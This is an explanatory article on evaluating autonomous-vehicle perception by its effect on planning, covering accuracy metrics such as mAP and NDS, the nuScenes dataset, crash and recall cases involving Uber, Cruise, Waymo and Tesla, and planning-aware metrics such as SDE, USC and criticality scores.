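# Planning-aware evaluation of perception in autonomous vehicles and its lessons for evaluating AI components

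## What a perception module does and what accuracy scores measure

A self-driving car's perception module is software that turns readings from cameras, lidar and radar into a list of the objects around the car, with a position, size, heading, speed and class for each. A separate program, the planner, uses that list to choose the car's path and speed. Researchers have mostly graded perception on accuracy, meaning how closely the list matches what was actually there. Planning-aware evaluation grades a perception error by its effect on the driving.

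The two approaches can disagree sharply. Suppose ten cars surround the *ego vehicle*, the automated car under evaluation. Two detectors each find nine of them and report nothing that isn't there. One misses a car parked far behind, and the other misses a braking car directly ahead. Both detectors get the same standard accuracy score. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) opens with a similar comparison and concludes that higher accuracy on a dataset does not guarantee safer driving.

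### From the sensors to the steering

Most automated cars today have a modular design, meaning they run a chain of separate programs (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*). Autoware, an open-source driving system, is a good example because its developers publish what each program passes to the next.

Perception starts with the sensors. Cameras produce images, lidar (a laser scanner) produces a cloud of three-dimensional points, and radar produces fewer points but also measures speed. Many cars have all three, partly because the sensors fail in different conditions.

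The detector takes sensor data from a single moment. According to Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design*, it outputs the pose (position and heading), shape and class of each object it finds. Each detection also has a confidence score, and an engineer has to choose the minimum score for passing a detection on. This minimum is 0.35 for Autoware's default lidar detector and 0.2 for its camera-only detector. Raising it reduces the number of *phantoms* (reported objects that do not exist) but increases the number of *misses* (real objects that the perception module does not report).

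Tracking links detections from one frame to the next, gives each object an identity and works out its velocity. This can correct a detector's mistakes. Autoware's tracker keeps an object when one of its detectors misses it, so a miss that lasts a single frame may never reach the planner. Tracking can also make a detector's mistakes worse. The simulated car in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) estimates an object's speed by dividing the distance between the object's last two box centres by the time between them. If the frames are a twentieth of a second apart, a box that jumps 20 centimetres gives a parked car an apparent speed of 4 metres per second.

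Prediction extends each track into the future. Autoware does this mainly by using the lanes on its map, and gives the planner a list of objects with their likely paths. Under Autoware's *Planning* interface, the planner also receives traffic-light states, a grid that marks blind spots, the map and the ego vehicle's motion. It receives obstacle points too, without shape or speed, so a car missing from the object list may still appear among these points.

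The planner outputs a trajectory, a series of positions with a speed and an acceleration at each. According to Autoware's *Control component design*, control software turns the trajectory into a target steering angle, speed and acceleration, and an adapter converts those targets into pedal and steering commands for the particular vehicle.

A detection error therefore passes through tracking, prediction and planning before it affects how the vehicle drives, and it can shrink or grow along the way. Detection benchmarks measure the error before most of these stages.

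### Precision, recall and mAP

Accuracy scores compare a perception module's output with *ground truth*, a description of what was really there. Human labellers produce it for recorded data, and the simulator supplies it for simulated data. An evaluator must then decide when a reported box and a true box count as the same object. The older rule uses *intersection-over-union* (IoU), the space two boxes share divided by the total space they cover. Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that do not overlap score 0. KITTI, the 2012 dataset that much of the field's practice descends from, requires an IoU of at least 0.7 for cars.

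The same position error lowers IoU more for small objects than for large ones. If the predicted box for a 4.5-metre car is off by 60 centimetres along the car's length, the IoU is still about 0.76, which counts as a match. If a pedestrian's 60-centimetre box is off sideways by the same amount, the IoU is zero. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) therefore matched boxes by the distance between their centres on the ground, at thresholds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. This changed the rankings. Under IoU, detectors scored zero on pedestrians and bicycles, so they couldn't be ranked on those classes. Under centre distance, a camera-based detector scored higher than two lidar-based ones on bicycles. But centre distance can be too lenient, since a car reported three metres to one side of its true position, most of a lane's width, still counts as found at the 4-metre threshold.

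*Precision* is the share of reported objects that are real. *Recall* is the share of real objects that the detector reports. Both detectors in the ten-car example have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.9.

Precision and recall depend on the minimum confidence an engineer requires of a detection, so benchmarks compute them at every setting. Lowering the minimum raises recall and usually reduces precision, and *average precision* is the area under the resulting curve. For both ten-car detectors, that area is 0.9. The nuScenes version discards the parts of the curve where precision or recall is below 10%, because they are noisy, and rescales the rest. *Mean average precision* (mAP) averages the result over object classes and, in nuScenes, over the four distance thresholds as well. These metrics require confidence scores. *On the Feasibility and Opportunity of Autoregressive 3D Object Detection*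 (2026) presents a detector that does not produce them, so it reports precision, recall and F1, which combines the two.

The calculation doesn't consider what an object is doing or whether it is in the ego vehicle's way, and it accounts for distance only crudely. nuScenes ignores objects beyond a set range for each class and treats everything inside that range alike. The evaluation software in Waymo's *3d detection* challenge can split results into three distance bands (under 35 metres, 35 to 50, and beyond), which at least lets researchers look at nearby objects separately.

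### The nuScenes Detection Score

A detector can find every object and still misjudge its speed or heading. The *nuScenes Detection Score* (NDS) tries to account for this with five error measures, which it computes only on boxes that match a real object within 2 metres:

- position error, in metres
- size error, as 1 minus the IoU after lining the two boxes up
- heading error, in radians
- speed error, in metres per second, counting direction as well
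- attribute error, the share of wrong labels for things like whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing

Each is an average over classes. The score caps each error at 1, subtracts it from 1, and gives the mean of the five results the same weight as mAP:

**NDS = ½ × [mAP + mean of (1 − min(1, error))]**

For example, a detector might have an mAP of 0.6 and errors of 0.3, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Subtracting each error from 1 gives 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.72. The NDS is the average of the mAP and this mean, which is 0.66.

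Two real detectors from the nuScenes paper show how much such averages can hide. PointPillars works from lidar and MonoDIS from camera images.

| | PointPillars | MonoDIS |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision, cars | 68.4% | 47.8% |
| Average precision, pedestrians | 59.7% | 37.0% |
| Average precision, bicycles | 1.1% | 24.5% |
| Average precision, traffic cones | 30.8% | 48.7% |
| mAP over ten classes | 30.5% | 30.4% |
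| Mean position error | 0.52 m | 0.74 m |
| Mean speed error | 0.32 m/s | 1.55 m/s |
| NDS | 45.3% | 38.4% |

PointPillars and MonoDIS have about the same mAP, yet PointPillars barely detects bicycles and MonoDIS is far worse on cars and pedestrians. Their averages match because mAP weights every class equally, so a gain on traffic cones can offset a loss on pedestrians. The two detectors' NDS scores differ, mostly because of their speed and position errors. But NDS caps the speed error, so MonoDIS's error of 1.55 metres per second lowers its score no more than an error of 10 would.

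NDS also builds in trade-offs that nobody derived from driving. A rise of 0.1 in mAP exactly offsets an extra 0.5 metres per second of mean speed error, or an extra 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) of mean heading error, as long as the errors stay under the cap. Whether either trade-off is a good one depends on the road and the planner.

### The nuScenes dataset

The score takes its name from a dataset that the self-driving company nuTonomy, later Motional, released in full in 2019. Human drivers took two small electric cars around Boston and Singapore, each with six cameras, five radars and a lidar. From about 15 hours of driving, the team picked 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, favouring busy intersections, construction sites, rare objects and dangerous situations such as jaywalking. Labellers drew boxes around the objects in two frames from each second of footage, producing about 40,000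 labelled frames with an average of 20 vehicles and 7 pedestrians in each. The labels cover 23 classes, and the detection task uses ten of them. Researchers train on 700 scenes, tune and compare on 150, and submit results on the remaining 150.

*nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) describes nuScenes as the standard benchmark for many driving tasks, but notes that gains on its detection leaderboard are slowing. *ExQuery*, a detection paper from November 2026, still reports mAP, NDS and the five errors on the same 150 validation scenes that detection papers have used for years. The detection task has also included a planning-aware metric since 2020, but mAP and NDS remain the usual headline figures. Other datasets have their own metrics, so *CAM3DNet* (2026), which tests one detector on nuScenes, Waymo Open and Argoverse 2, reports a different set for each.

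The data's limits affect any score computed from it. The cars averaged 16 kilometres an hour, so nuScenes provides little evidence about errors at motorway speed, where a late detection leaves much less room to respond. The ground truth is also biased towards lidar. Labellers kept objects that returned a lidar or radar signal even if no camera could see them, and Fong and colleagues, two of whom worked on the original dataset, concede that this can penalise camera-only detectors unfairly.

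### Open loop and closed loop

Scoring a detector on nuScenes is *open-loop evaluation* because the detector's output doesn't affect the recording. In *closed-loop evaluation*, the system drives in a simulator or on a road, and each action changes what it perceives next.

When the detector misses the braking car in the recording, the next frame still shows that car at a safe distance because the human driver slowed down, and the detector gets another chance to find it. The open-loop score counts one missed object in one frame. In a closed loop, the ego vehicle carries on at speed, the gap closes, and the next frame comes from a worse position. The detector might still find the car in time, or the vehicle might crash, but the open-loop score would be the same either way.

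The same difficulty arises in evaluating planners. Researchers often score planners on nuScenes by how close the planned path comes to the one the human driver took over the next three seconds. Fong and colleagues describe the finding that a planner using only the ego vehicle's past and present motion, with no camera, lidar or map input, could match or beat the best methods on this test. This is possible because a car's motion usually changes little over three seconds. They conclude that the field should switch to closed-loop simulation to evaluate planners.

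### Why accuracy became the standard

mAP probably persists partly out of inertia. Object detection inherited the metric from PASCAL VOC, an early image-recognition contest with no connection to driving. But there are also good reasons to keep using it.

The most obvious advantage of scoring perception on recorded data is speed. Schreier and colleagues needed about four minutes to compute offline scores for a detector, and three days on one graphics card to test the same detector on 36 simulated routes. Road testing is harder still. Philion and colleagues point out that as systems improve, failures concentrate in rare situations, so a reliable estimate takes an enormous number of miles, and no two drives present the same situations. Recorded data presents the same situations in every test, and testing on it puts no one at risk.

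Fixed recordings also let laboratories compare results without sharing software, though the benchmark needs careful design. KITTI splits its results by class and difficulty and has no overall score, and according to Fong and colleagues, most papers ended up comparing only results for cars of medium difficulty. nuScenes has a single leaderboard and one main score. Fong and colleagues examined 32 detection methods across three datasets and found a correlation of 99.7% between validation and test results on nuScenes, compared with 89.8% on Waymo's dataset and 82.4% on KITTI. A lead on one part of nuScenes is therefore very likely to hold on another, which is evidence that the measurement is stable but not that it is connected with safe driving.

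The best argument for accuracy scores is that they do not depend on any one planner. Autoware, a modular system, advertises that its object detector can be replaced without changing the tracking, planning and control software, and the planner can be changed just as easily. A score with a particular planner built into it might change each time that planner is updated, even if the detector stays the same. There is also a safety argument for evaluating modules separately. Ullrich and colleagues note that fixed interfaces let engineers check one module against its specification and upgrade it without checking the whole car again. This requires a specification that makes sense for the module alone.

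Philion and colleagues want to replace these scores, but they accept the main argument for them, which is that it is hard to justify weighting one detection above another without knowing what task the detector will serve. The designers of a public benchmark are in roughly that position because its users will attach their detectors to planners the designers have never seen, whereas a company that builds both its own detector and its own planner knows how the detector will be used.

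## How perception errors have led to crashes, recalls and needless braking

A perception error causes harm only if it changes how the car drives, and many errors disappear before that happens. Crash investigations and recall filings describe some that did affect driving. In several of these cases, the car had already detected what it hit or should have stopped for.

### Which errors tracking and replanning absorb

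A planner produces a new trajectory several times a second, so a plan based on one bad frame has little time to take effect. At 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour), a car covers 2 metres in a tenth of a second. If the detector misses an object for that long, the tracker may fill the gap, and if it doesn't, the next plan can usually compensate for the lost 2 metres. During a two-second miss, the car covers 40 metres, which may be the whole distance to the object. Misses in successive frames often share a cause, such as an unusual vehicle or a blocked view, so long misses are more likely than they would be if errors were independent from frame to frame.

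A tracker can filter out brief phantoms by waiting for several detections before it confirms an object, but this also delays confirming real ones. At ten frames a second, waiting for a third detection adds 0.2 seconds before the planner can respond to a child stepping off the kerb. A phantom that persists is still confirmed, and the car brakes needlessly. Late detection is also hard to compensate for because a newly visible object has no earlier track for the software to extend.

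Tracking also averages out random jitter in an object's position, but it can't remove a constant bias. Half a metre of sideways bias can make a parked car appear to be in the ego vehicle's lane when it isn't, or the reverse, while the same error along the road rarely matters at long range. Averaging improves speed estimates too, but makes them lag behind the true speed. If the car ahead brakes hard, a smoothed estimate of its speed stays too high for a few frames and the ego vehicle starts braking late.

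Misclassifying an object mostly affects the plan through prediction, because prediction software forecasts different movements for a pedestrian, a bicycle and a car. A class that keeps changing can be worse than one that is consistently wrong if the software discards the object's history at each change, as Uber's test car did.

### Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published the car's logged data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 miles per hour, and tracked her until the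 crash, but it never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Stationary after each change, otherwise along the left lane |
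| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software predicted an object's path from its recorded positions and from a goal that depended on its label. Whenever her label changed, the software ignored her earlier positions and usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When it kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" long enough to build up a short history, it assumed she would follow the lane, but she was walking across the lanes towards the car. For 4.1 seconds the system detected her but predicted a path that gave the car no reason to brake.

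The car had enough room to stop for much of that time. At 3.9 seconds before impact it was 243 feet (74 metres) away, and it needed roughly 42 metres to stop within Uber's braking limits. Even a correct label might not have prevented the crash, because Uber's design did not account for jaywalkers. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. To predict that they would cross, it had to rely on their measured velocity, which it could do only if it had classified them as pedestrians continuously.

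The planner then delayed the response further. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her to the right, but by 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible. Uber was worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres, so it had programmed the system to suppress braking for one second in an emergency while the system checked the hazard or the human operator took over.

After that second, the system could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Uber capped braking at 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly it could build up, so reaching the cap took 1.4 seconds. The system sounded an alarm and began planning a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

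The perception system misclassified the pedestrian, the interface with prediction discarded her tracking history, and the planner's rules prevented hard braking. An accuracy score would have reflected only the misclassification, and a score that ignored class would have missed even that, counting her as detected. Benchmarks such as nuScenes match boxes class by class, so a pedestrian labelled as a bicycle counts as one missed pedestrian and one false bicycle detection. The penalty is the same whether the wrong label is steady or keeps changing.

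The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, rather than any of these faults. She had looked down for about five of the last six seconds before impact. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors, and found that Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking without fully replacing it. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's history when the label changes and to brake hard even when a collision is unavoidable. Uber told investigators that the new software would have classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before impact. Because Uber changed several things at once, we can't tell from this which change would have saved her.

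### Cruise's robotaxi in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Exponent concluded that the robotaxi had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

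Carrier Management (2024) gives Exponent's account of what came next. The first collision happened one car length ahead, in the adjacent lane, and Exponent concluded that the robotaxi could not have predicted it. The robotaxi slowed slightly a fraction of a second before it struck her. She fell, leaving most of her body except her legs outside the lidar's view, and the left wheel ran over her before the car stopped. It could have stayed there, but the software had misclassified the frontal impact as a side collision, so the car pulled over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

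In a recall filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, Cruise explained how the wrong classification led to the pull-over. After a collision, the software chose between staying put and pulling out of traffic based on who was involved and the location and apparent severity of the impact. The defect could appear when the car hit a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path.

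The first fault was a perception error about the location of the impact, which neither mAP nor NDS measures because both score object detection. According to Exponent, the object list was accurate up to the collision. The planner's rule for the wrong category of impact then made the car move dangerously. The system had tracked the pedestrian until the collision, so a rule against moving off until it had located her again might have kept the car still.

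Regulators did not have a full account of the crash at first. Three minutes after it, the car transmitted a 14-second video that showed the collision but not the dragging, according to The Autopian, which drew on a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because, it alleged, Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Outsiders' understanding of what went wrong comes largely from investigations by Exponent and Quinn Emanuel, both of which Cruise paid for. The legal scholar Smith (2024) noted that Quinn Emanuel's clients included General Motors and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions.

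### Waymo's recalls

A robotaxi recall usually means a software update or a restriction on where the cars can drive. Waymo owns its cars and writes its own recall filings, which are the source of the figures below up to June 2026. The November figures come mainly from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

| Recall | Vehicles | Reported events | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
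| Towed vehicles, February 2024 | 444 | 2 collisions | Software updated by January 2024 |
| Poles, June 2024 | 672 | 1 collision | Software and maps updated by June 2024 |
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | 12 citations, no collisions | Software updated by November 2025; NHTSA is reviewing the fix |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | 1 car drove into floodwater | Driving restrictions; final fix in development at filing |
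| Freeway construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | 13 entries | Software updated by 29 June 2026 |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | 11 entries, no collisions | Freeway driving halted; no final fix |
| Manual traffic control, November 2026 | 4,488 | 1 collision | Software updated by 6 November 2026 |

Waymo also issued a recall in 2025 over gates and chains. In all five recall filings from February 2024 to June 2026, the field for the cause is blank or marked as not reported, so readers have to infer the cause from the description of the defect. The filings also cover only faults that led to a recall, so they can't be used to estimate how often perception errors are harmless.

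Waymo recalled its software after two of its cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other while a tow truck was pulling it backwards and at an angle. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the software may have wrongly predicted the pickup's motion. A detector could have reported the pickup's position, size and heading perfectly, and received a perfect score, without preventing either collision. In another crash, a Cruise car braked too late and ran into a bus at about 10 miles per hour. The company traced the crash to an error in predicting how articulated vehicles move.

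A prediction error also led to the school-bus recall. In August 2025 Waymo changed how its software predicts other road users' intentions. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software could then wrongly determine that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. The cars had slowed or stopped first, so they had detected the bus, and a detection score would not have revealed the error.

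The fix may not have been enough. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported on 9 November that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished updating the cars. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reported 19 violations in Austin's schools and six in Atlanta's. Waymo said it had received no school-bus citations since March.

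The pole recall involved a perception output that standard benchmarks don't grade, and the nuScenes detection task doesn't include poles. Waymo's perception system gives objects a "damage score", apparently an estimate of how harmful hitting them would be. In May 2024, a car pulling over in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision could happen when the score was too low and the map showed no hard road edge in front of the pole. Perception and the map therefore shared the fault.

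By Waymo's account, the flooding case was a planning failure. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company describes an empty car that detected potentially impassable water on a road with a 40 mph speed limit, slowed down and kept going. Better detection would have helped only if it had changed the car's estimate of how deep or dangerous the water was.

The cause of the freeway errors is harder to identify. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp-closure signs in April 2026, a perception failure that a test of sign recognition might have caught. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo attributed this to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone", which leaves open whether perception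 or planning was at fault. Even if a detector finds every cone and gets a perfect score on cones, the system may still fail to recognise that together they close a lane.

Waymo updated the software in June, but eight more cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated the software again on 6 November, and that three cars drove into coned-off lanes a few days later. California then banned Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide.

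Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall over manual traffic control followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed a police officer's directions and then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. The fault was probably in how the system kept track of the instruction while the officer was hidden. An evaluation on nuScenes would not count a fully hidden officer as a miss, because of how the dataset is labelled.

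Sometimes a hazard is hidden until very late. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school, causing what Waymo described as minor injuries. NHTSA and the NTSB opened investigations. If the child was hidden until the last moment, the relevant question is whether the car should have been going more slowly past parked cars at school drop-off time, which can't be judged from a detection score.

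### Unexpected braking in Teslas

Drivers have reported Teslas braking for no apparent reason, often called phantom braking. NHTSA opened an investigation in February 2022 into about 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars and closed it on 29 June 2026. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) lists 1,182 complaints to the agency and about 25,900 reports in total, most of them from Tesla, but no crashes or injuries.

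Tesla released software updates in early 2022 to address the braking. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA also found that the cars stayed in their lanes and did not slow enough for the vehicle behind to hit them. These findings concern the danger of the braking and don't establish its cause. Basenor's *NHTSA Closes 2022 Tesla Phantom Braking Probe*, a post on a vendor's blog, suggests that Tesla's 2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone was a likely factor. This is plausible, but the fault could also have been in prediction or planning.

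If phantom detections caused the braking, precision would have been only a crude measure of the problem, because it doesn't account for whether a phantom lasted long enough to trigger the brakes. The absence of crashes suggests that brief needless braking is much less dangerous than missing a pedestrian, but these cars had human drivers who could press the accelerator, which a driverless car lacks. The reports are also an unreliable guide to how often the braking happened, because drivers who got used to it may have stopped complaining.

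Two other Tesla investigations involved perception failures. One concerned crashes in fog, glare and similar conditions by cars using Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software, which still requires human supervision. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers about 2.41 million vehicles and describes the problem as a failure to detect that visibility had become too poor and to warn the driver. A detector's score on recordings made in good visibility would not measure this failure. NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation on 18 March 2026.

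The other investigation covered nearly 2.6 million Teslas with a feature that lets owners move their cars by phone. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reported about 100 crashes, mostly minor and at low speed, and no injuries. One of Tesla's six fixes added object detections from a second neural network, which suggests that undetected objects were part of the problem. NHTSA closed the case in April 2026 but said that closing it was not a finding that no safety defect existed, according to Electrek.

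## Weighting errors by distance, speed and braking effort

The simplest planning-aware metrics are geometric. They estimate how much an error matters from the positions, speeds and shapes of the objects involved, without running a planner. Any team can compute them from a labelled recording. Deng, Qi and colleagues (2021) prefer this approach in *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective* because scores that depend on a particular learned planner are hard to compare.

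### Distance from the car and from its path

Distance is the crudest measure of danger. Deng and colleagues, who worked at Waymo and Google, divide each object's weight by the cube of its distance from the ego vehicle and compute precision and recall from the weighted counts. An object 10 metres away therefore counts 64 times as much as one 40 metres away. Using the cube is a judgement, and a smaller power would favour nearby objects less. In simulation, Schreier and colleagues found that inverse-distance weighting made mAP a better predictor of collisions but a worse predictor of overall driving performance.

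Distance weighting would separate the two detectors in the ten-car example, but not if the parked car were as close as the braking one.

Deng and colleagues also replace IoU with a measure of position error that depends on the ego vehicle's heading. They draw one line through the ego vehicle along its heading and a second at right angles to the first. An object's lateral distance is the gap between the first line and the nearest point on the object's boundary. This distance determines whether the car can pass the object. The longitudinal distance is measured the same way from the second line and determines how soon the car must slow down. *Support Distance Error* (SDE) is the larger of the detector's errors in these two distances. A detection counts as correct if its SDE is below 20 centimetres.

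A box can overlap the real object almost perfectly and still have a corner sticking out into the ego vehicle's path. To find out how often this matters, the team enlarged the ego vehicle's outline by 80% and looked for overlaps with other objects in Waymo's recordings, once using the objects' real shapes and once using a detector's boxes. The mean IoU was almost the same when both checks showed an overlap (0.903) as when only one did (0.904), but the mean SDE was 11 centimetres in the first case and 16 in the second. These were near passes by an enlarged car, not real collisions, but they show that SDE detects a kind of error that IoU misses.

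Combining SDE with distance weighting also changed the ranking of detectors. PointPillars scored well below another lidar detector, PV-RCNN, on IoU-based average precision (0.720 against 0.797) but slightly above it on the new score (0.817 against 0.808). Some of the error comes from representing cars as boxes, because cars have rounded corners. Within 5 metres, even the hand-labelled boxes had a mean SDE of about 6 centimetres.

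### Boxes that cover the real object

SDE treats a 30-centimetre error the same whether the box sticks out too far or leaves part of the object uncovered. The first error may cause needless braking, while the second may lead the planner to treat part of a real car as free space. In *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) penalise only the second. They require a predicted box to cover the whole object as seen from the ego vehicle and to be no farther away than the object. They later named these requirements *Uncompromising Spatial Constraints* (USC).

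Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, turn each requirement into a score between 0 and 1:

- *Intersection-over-ground-truth* (IoGT) is the share of the real object's outline that the predicted box covers in the view from the car. Unlike IoU, it doesn't penalise a box for being too large.
- The *average distance ratio* (ADR) compares three points on the side of the object facing the car: the nearest point and the visible left and right corners. For each, it divides the true distance by the predicted distance and caps the result at 1. ADR is the geometric mean of the three. (The printed formula has "max" where the paper's own description requires "min".)

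USC is the product of IoGT and ADR. If a predicted box covers 90% of a car's outline and places all three points 10% too far away, IoGT is 0.9, ADR is about 0.91 and USC is about 0.82. A box that covers the whole outline and is 10% too close has a USC of 1.

A detector that placed every box just in front of the ego vehicle would satisfy both requirements but prevent the car from moving. Liao and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using the score alongside accuracy metrics. Their combined score, NDS-USC, is the average of NDS and the mean USC-based score over object classes. On nuScenes, two detectors with strong mAP and NDS, the camera-based PGD and the lidar-and-camera BEVFusion, did less well on the USC component. Liao and colleagues also report that NDS-USC tracked simulated collision rates more closely than mAP or NDS.

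USC evaluates one frame at a time, so it can miss errors that are inconsistent between frames. Suppose a detector places a stationary car 3 metres too close in one frame and 1 metre too close in the next. Both boxes pass, but a tracker comparing them may estimate that the car is moving away, and the planner may then brake too late.

### Zones where an object can matter

USC also gives a car driving away the same weight as one about to cross the ego vehicle's path. One way to tell them apart is to work out which objects could cause a collision in the next few seconds. *Reachability analysis* does this by calculating every position a vehicle could reach in that time, given limits on how hard it can accelerate, brake and steer.

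*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes the region where neither full braking nor full steering can prevent a collision that has not happened yet. For a stationary obstacle, the region grows roughly with braking distance, which quadruples when speed doubles. A car braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 7 metres to stop from 10 metres per second and about 29 metres from 20. For a moving obstacle, the region also depends on the obstacle's motion relative to the car.

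Topan and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to perception. According to *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (2024), they built a safety zone around the ego vehicle using Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method for computing such regions under worst-case behaviour. An evaluator can then check whether the detector found the objects inside the zone and give less weight to misses outside it. The zone is reliable only if the assumed limits on movement are realistic. Generous limits produce a large zone that includes many harmless objects, while tight limits may exclude a driver who does something unusual. Lyssenko and colleagues reduced the problem by assuming that the ego vehicle stays in its lane and using a map to limit where it can go.

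*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025; first presented in 2020) defines critical objects using *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), a set of driving rules with formulas for safe distances. The safe following distance, for example, leaves enough room to stop if the car in front brakes as hard as it can and the following car reacts late and brakes only moderately. The metric predicts everyone's movements over slightly more than the time the ego vehicle needs to stop. If an undetected object comes closer than the safe distance in that time, the metric counts the miss as critical.

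The metric then uses the impact speed and whether the object is a vehicle or someone unprotected, such as a cyclist, to estimate how bad a collision would be. It multiplies the frame's accuracy score by 0.9 for a collision with almost no effect, 0.75 for a risk of minor injury, 0.5 for serious injury and 0 for a high probability of death. If there are several critical misses, only the worst counts. Late detection lowers the score further.

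Volk and colleagues increased the speeds in one KITTI scene so that a collision would occur. The detector found five of the nine objects with no false positives, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 56%. One of the objects it missed was a cyclist, and its safety score was 0. Of two camera-based detectors compared across their KITTI recordings, Faster R-CNN had a higher mAP than YOLOv3 (0.64 against 0.51) but a slightly lower safety score (0.46 against 0.48).

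A score of 0 is reasonable for a frame with a potentially fatal miss, but it gives a developer little information, because a detector that misses one cyclist scores the same as one that misses five.

### Criticality scores

Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, give each object a weight between 0 and 1 instead of sorting objects into critical and harmless. Their *Object Criticality Model* assumes that the ego vehicle and the object both keep their current velocity, and computes how far apart they are now, how close they will come and how soon. It turns each quantity x into a score using a limit Z, beyond which the score is 0:

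**score = max(0, 1 − (x ÷ Z)²)**

It then combines the scores for distance, closest pass and time:

**criticality = 1 − (1 − distance score) × (1 − pass score) × (1 − time score)**

One of the paper's settings uses limits of 20 metres for both distance and the closest pass, and 8 seconds for time. With these limits, a car 16 metres away that will pass within 2 metres in 2 seconds scores 0.36 for distance, 0.99 for the closest pass and 0.94 for time, which combine to a criticality of almost 1. If a car at the same distance is moving away, the model sets its pass and time scores to 0, so its criticality is 0.36.

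The formula works poorly when the ego vehicle is following another car at about the same speed, which is very common. If the car directly ahead is 0.1 metres per second slower, the two are on course to meet eventually, so the pass score and the criticality are both 1. If it is 0.1 metres per second faster, the criticality drops to 0.36. Detectors' speed errors are usually larger than that. The model also leaves out the main danger to a following car, which is that the car ahead may brake.

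Ceccarelli and Montecchi use the weights to define new versions of precision and recall. *Safety-weighted recall* is the total criticality of the detected objects divided by the total criticality of the objects actually present, so missing a dangerous object lowers it more than missing a harmless one. False detections lower *reliability-weighted precision* in proportion to how dangerous the objects would be if real, because those that seem most dangerous are the most likely to interrupt the drive. Underestimating the danger of a detected object also lowers recall, and overestimating it lowers precision.

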